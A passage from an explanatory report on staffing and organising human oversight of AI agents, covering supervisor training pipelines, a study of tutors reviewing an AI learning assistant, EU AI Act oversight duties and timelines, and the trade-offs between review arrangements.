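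The shortage would appear only after a long delay. Suppose a company has 20 supervisors, two leave each year, and a new hire needs four years to become competent. The company then needs about eight people in training at any time. If it stops hiring juniors today, those eight will replace everyone who leaves over the next four years, so the number of supervisors will stay at 20. After that, it will fall by two a year. If the company notices only when the decline begins and starts hiring again, the first new supervisors will be ready four years later, when it has 12 supervisors left.

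Automated checks might reduce the number of supervisors a company needs before the shortage arrives, which seems realistic for faults a program can test for. But someone still has to decide what the checks should look for and investigate when they fail, and the people best able to do that have usually done the work themselves. A company that expects checks to reduce its need for supervisors should be able to show that they already catch faults its current supervisors would have caught.

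New kinds of training could also shorten the four years. Trainees could review hundreds of results with seeded errors and get an immediate explanation of each miss, giving them more practice at finding faults than juniors normally get. The Norwegian results suggest that working with AI help isn't enough, since the less experienced doctors did better with the software but kept no measurable gain without it. A fair test would randomly assign new hires either to do a third of their tasks by hand or to use agents for everything, then compare how many seeded errors each group caught after a year. Until somebody runs such a test, it is risky to cut junior hiring on the assumption that training will fill the gap.

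### What makes the job tolerable

Competent people also have to be willing to keep supervising. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months with eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant. The assistant chatted with 159 students about their exercises for a statistics course. Each tutor read at least five anonymous conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

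The tutors mostly found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they did the work. They disliked the repetition, the lack of visible effect and the distance from students. One said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since the tutors had taken the job to help students.

In week nine, the researchers changed the interface to let tutors filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less.

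The tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which one tutor said created "a sense of community". Seven of the eight rated their sense of mastery higher than before, but only one rated the task as more social. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing may have made the tutors more aware of how little contact the task offered.

The tutors also kept doubting that their comments mattered. Their doubt was reasonable, because the comments changed the assistant only once all semester. The lecturer wanted to establish the comments' quality before exposing students to changes based on them. Reviewing won't feel useful if nobody acts on the comments, however good the dashboard is, so a team that asks people to review agents should tell them what changed as a result and stop collecting comments it doesn't intend to use.

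Supervisors see their effect sooner when they check each message before it is sent. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British classroom trial in which human tutors edited drafts by an AI model called LearnLM. About a fifth of their edits adjusted the tone or persona, and one tutor liked to greet students who came back for more help. Checking drafts gives supervisors contact with the people they help, but someone has to approve every message.

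Participants in the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) found rechecking straightforward results boring and tiring, and preferred to review ambiguous or extreme ones. But if supervisors can choose what to review, faults in dull work could go unnoticed. A team could let them choose half of their cases and select the rest at random.

The tutors' experience also shows a problem with competence tests. Several said they didn't know how the assistant was supposed to behave, and one noticed that their criticism in one chat contradicted what they wanted in another. Someone with the authority to decide what counts as an error has to do so before the test begins.

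The study can't establish how much each change helped, because it had only eight tutors, no comparison group and about three weeks with the new interface. It also didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it's unclear whether more satisfying oversight is also more effective.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and education. This would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but usually not one that repairs ordinary software.

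Article 14 deals mainly with the provider, the company that develops the system. In a legal summary for Langer and colleagues, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains that the provider must choose suitable oversight measures and either build them into the system or tell the organizations using it how to carry them out. Oversight must take place while the system is in use and match its risks, level of autonomy and context. Supervisors must be able to intervene, for example by stopping the system or overriding its output. They should also be able to interpret that output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

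Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. These people can be employees who use the system in their own work or people from outside the organization. Private individuals who use AI for themselves have no such duty.

These obligations don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, amended the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new timetable covers the part of the Act that contains both articles. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) shows the rules starting on December 2, 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products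 (Annex I). *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, says the changes keep the Act's core requirements and mainly give organizations more time.

The Act doesn't say how many agents one person may oversee, how many decisions they may make in an hour or how long each decision should take. A company that gave one trained person 500 agents could still be breaking the law, because that person might lack the necessary support or any realistic ability to intervene. But a regulator would have to argue this case by case.

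Technical standards may eventually give more detail, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Lawyers at the seminar concluded that legal criteria alone can't determine how much oversight is sufficient. A company preparing for 2027 would get better evidence from measuring its supervisors' detection rate at their actual workload than from keeping only their training certificates.

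### Who should be responsible

For most agents, the obvious supervisor is the person who started them. Organizations can also set up a dedicated team, rotate the duty or have two people share it.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each user supervises their own agents | Knows the goal and the background | Wants the work finished, so may approve it too easily |
| Dedicated team | Gets regular practice and has no stake in the result | Lacks background and may stop doing the underlying work |
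| Rotation | People get a rest and keep up their other skills | Each handover takes time and can lose information |
| Two people share the duty | A second chance to catch each fault | Takes more time, and each may rely on the other |

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that an agent's supervisor be someone who doesn't benefit when its work is accepted. They also want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. Making users supervise their own agents almost inevitably conflicts with the first recommendation. A developer with a deadline, for example, has a reason to accept code that a colleague might question. But having an outsider review everything would be slow.

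A dedicated team, like the remote assistants for driverless cars, would suit work that arrives in large volumes and needs little background knowledge. Its members could take the same competence test and share one queue. They would also face the repetition and distance that bothered the tutors, who at least had other teaching to do. A day of ordinary project work each week would add variety and keep up their skills.

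Rotation makes the most sense for live monitoring, where attention fades quickly. Suppose each handover takes 15 minutes of two people's time. An eight-hour day split into two-hour shifts needs three handovers, or 90 minutes of work, while four-hour shifts need one, or 30 minutes. The extra hour is worthwhile only if supervisors catch noticeably more errors on shorter shifts, which the team can check by planting errors early and late in each shift.

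Sharing the duty helps less than it would if reviewers' misses were unrelated, because some faults are hard for everyone to catch. If two reviewers each catch 60% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. But if half of the faults are easy enough that both reviewers always catch them, and each has only a 20% chance of catching a hard one, each still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only 68%. Two reviewers with different expertise are therefore likely to catch more than two with the same background. They should also record their judgments separately before they talk, so that neither follows the other.

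None of the research here compares these arrangements directly, so the choice depends on judgment for now. Most teams can sensibly start by letting users supervise work that is easy to undo and requiring a second, independent person for the few actions that aren't, such as deleting customer records. The team should name one person who can stop the agent at any given hour, because people who share a duty can each assume someone else is watching. It can then try another arrangement on randomly chosen projects, with the same kinds of seeded errors, and compare the detection rates and total minutes people spend.
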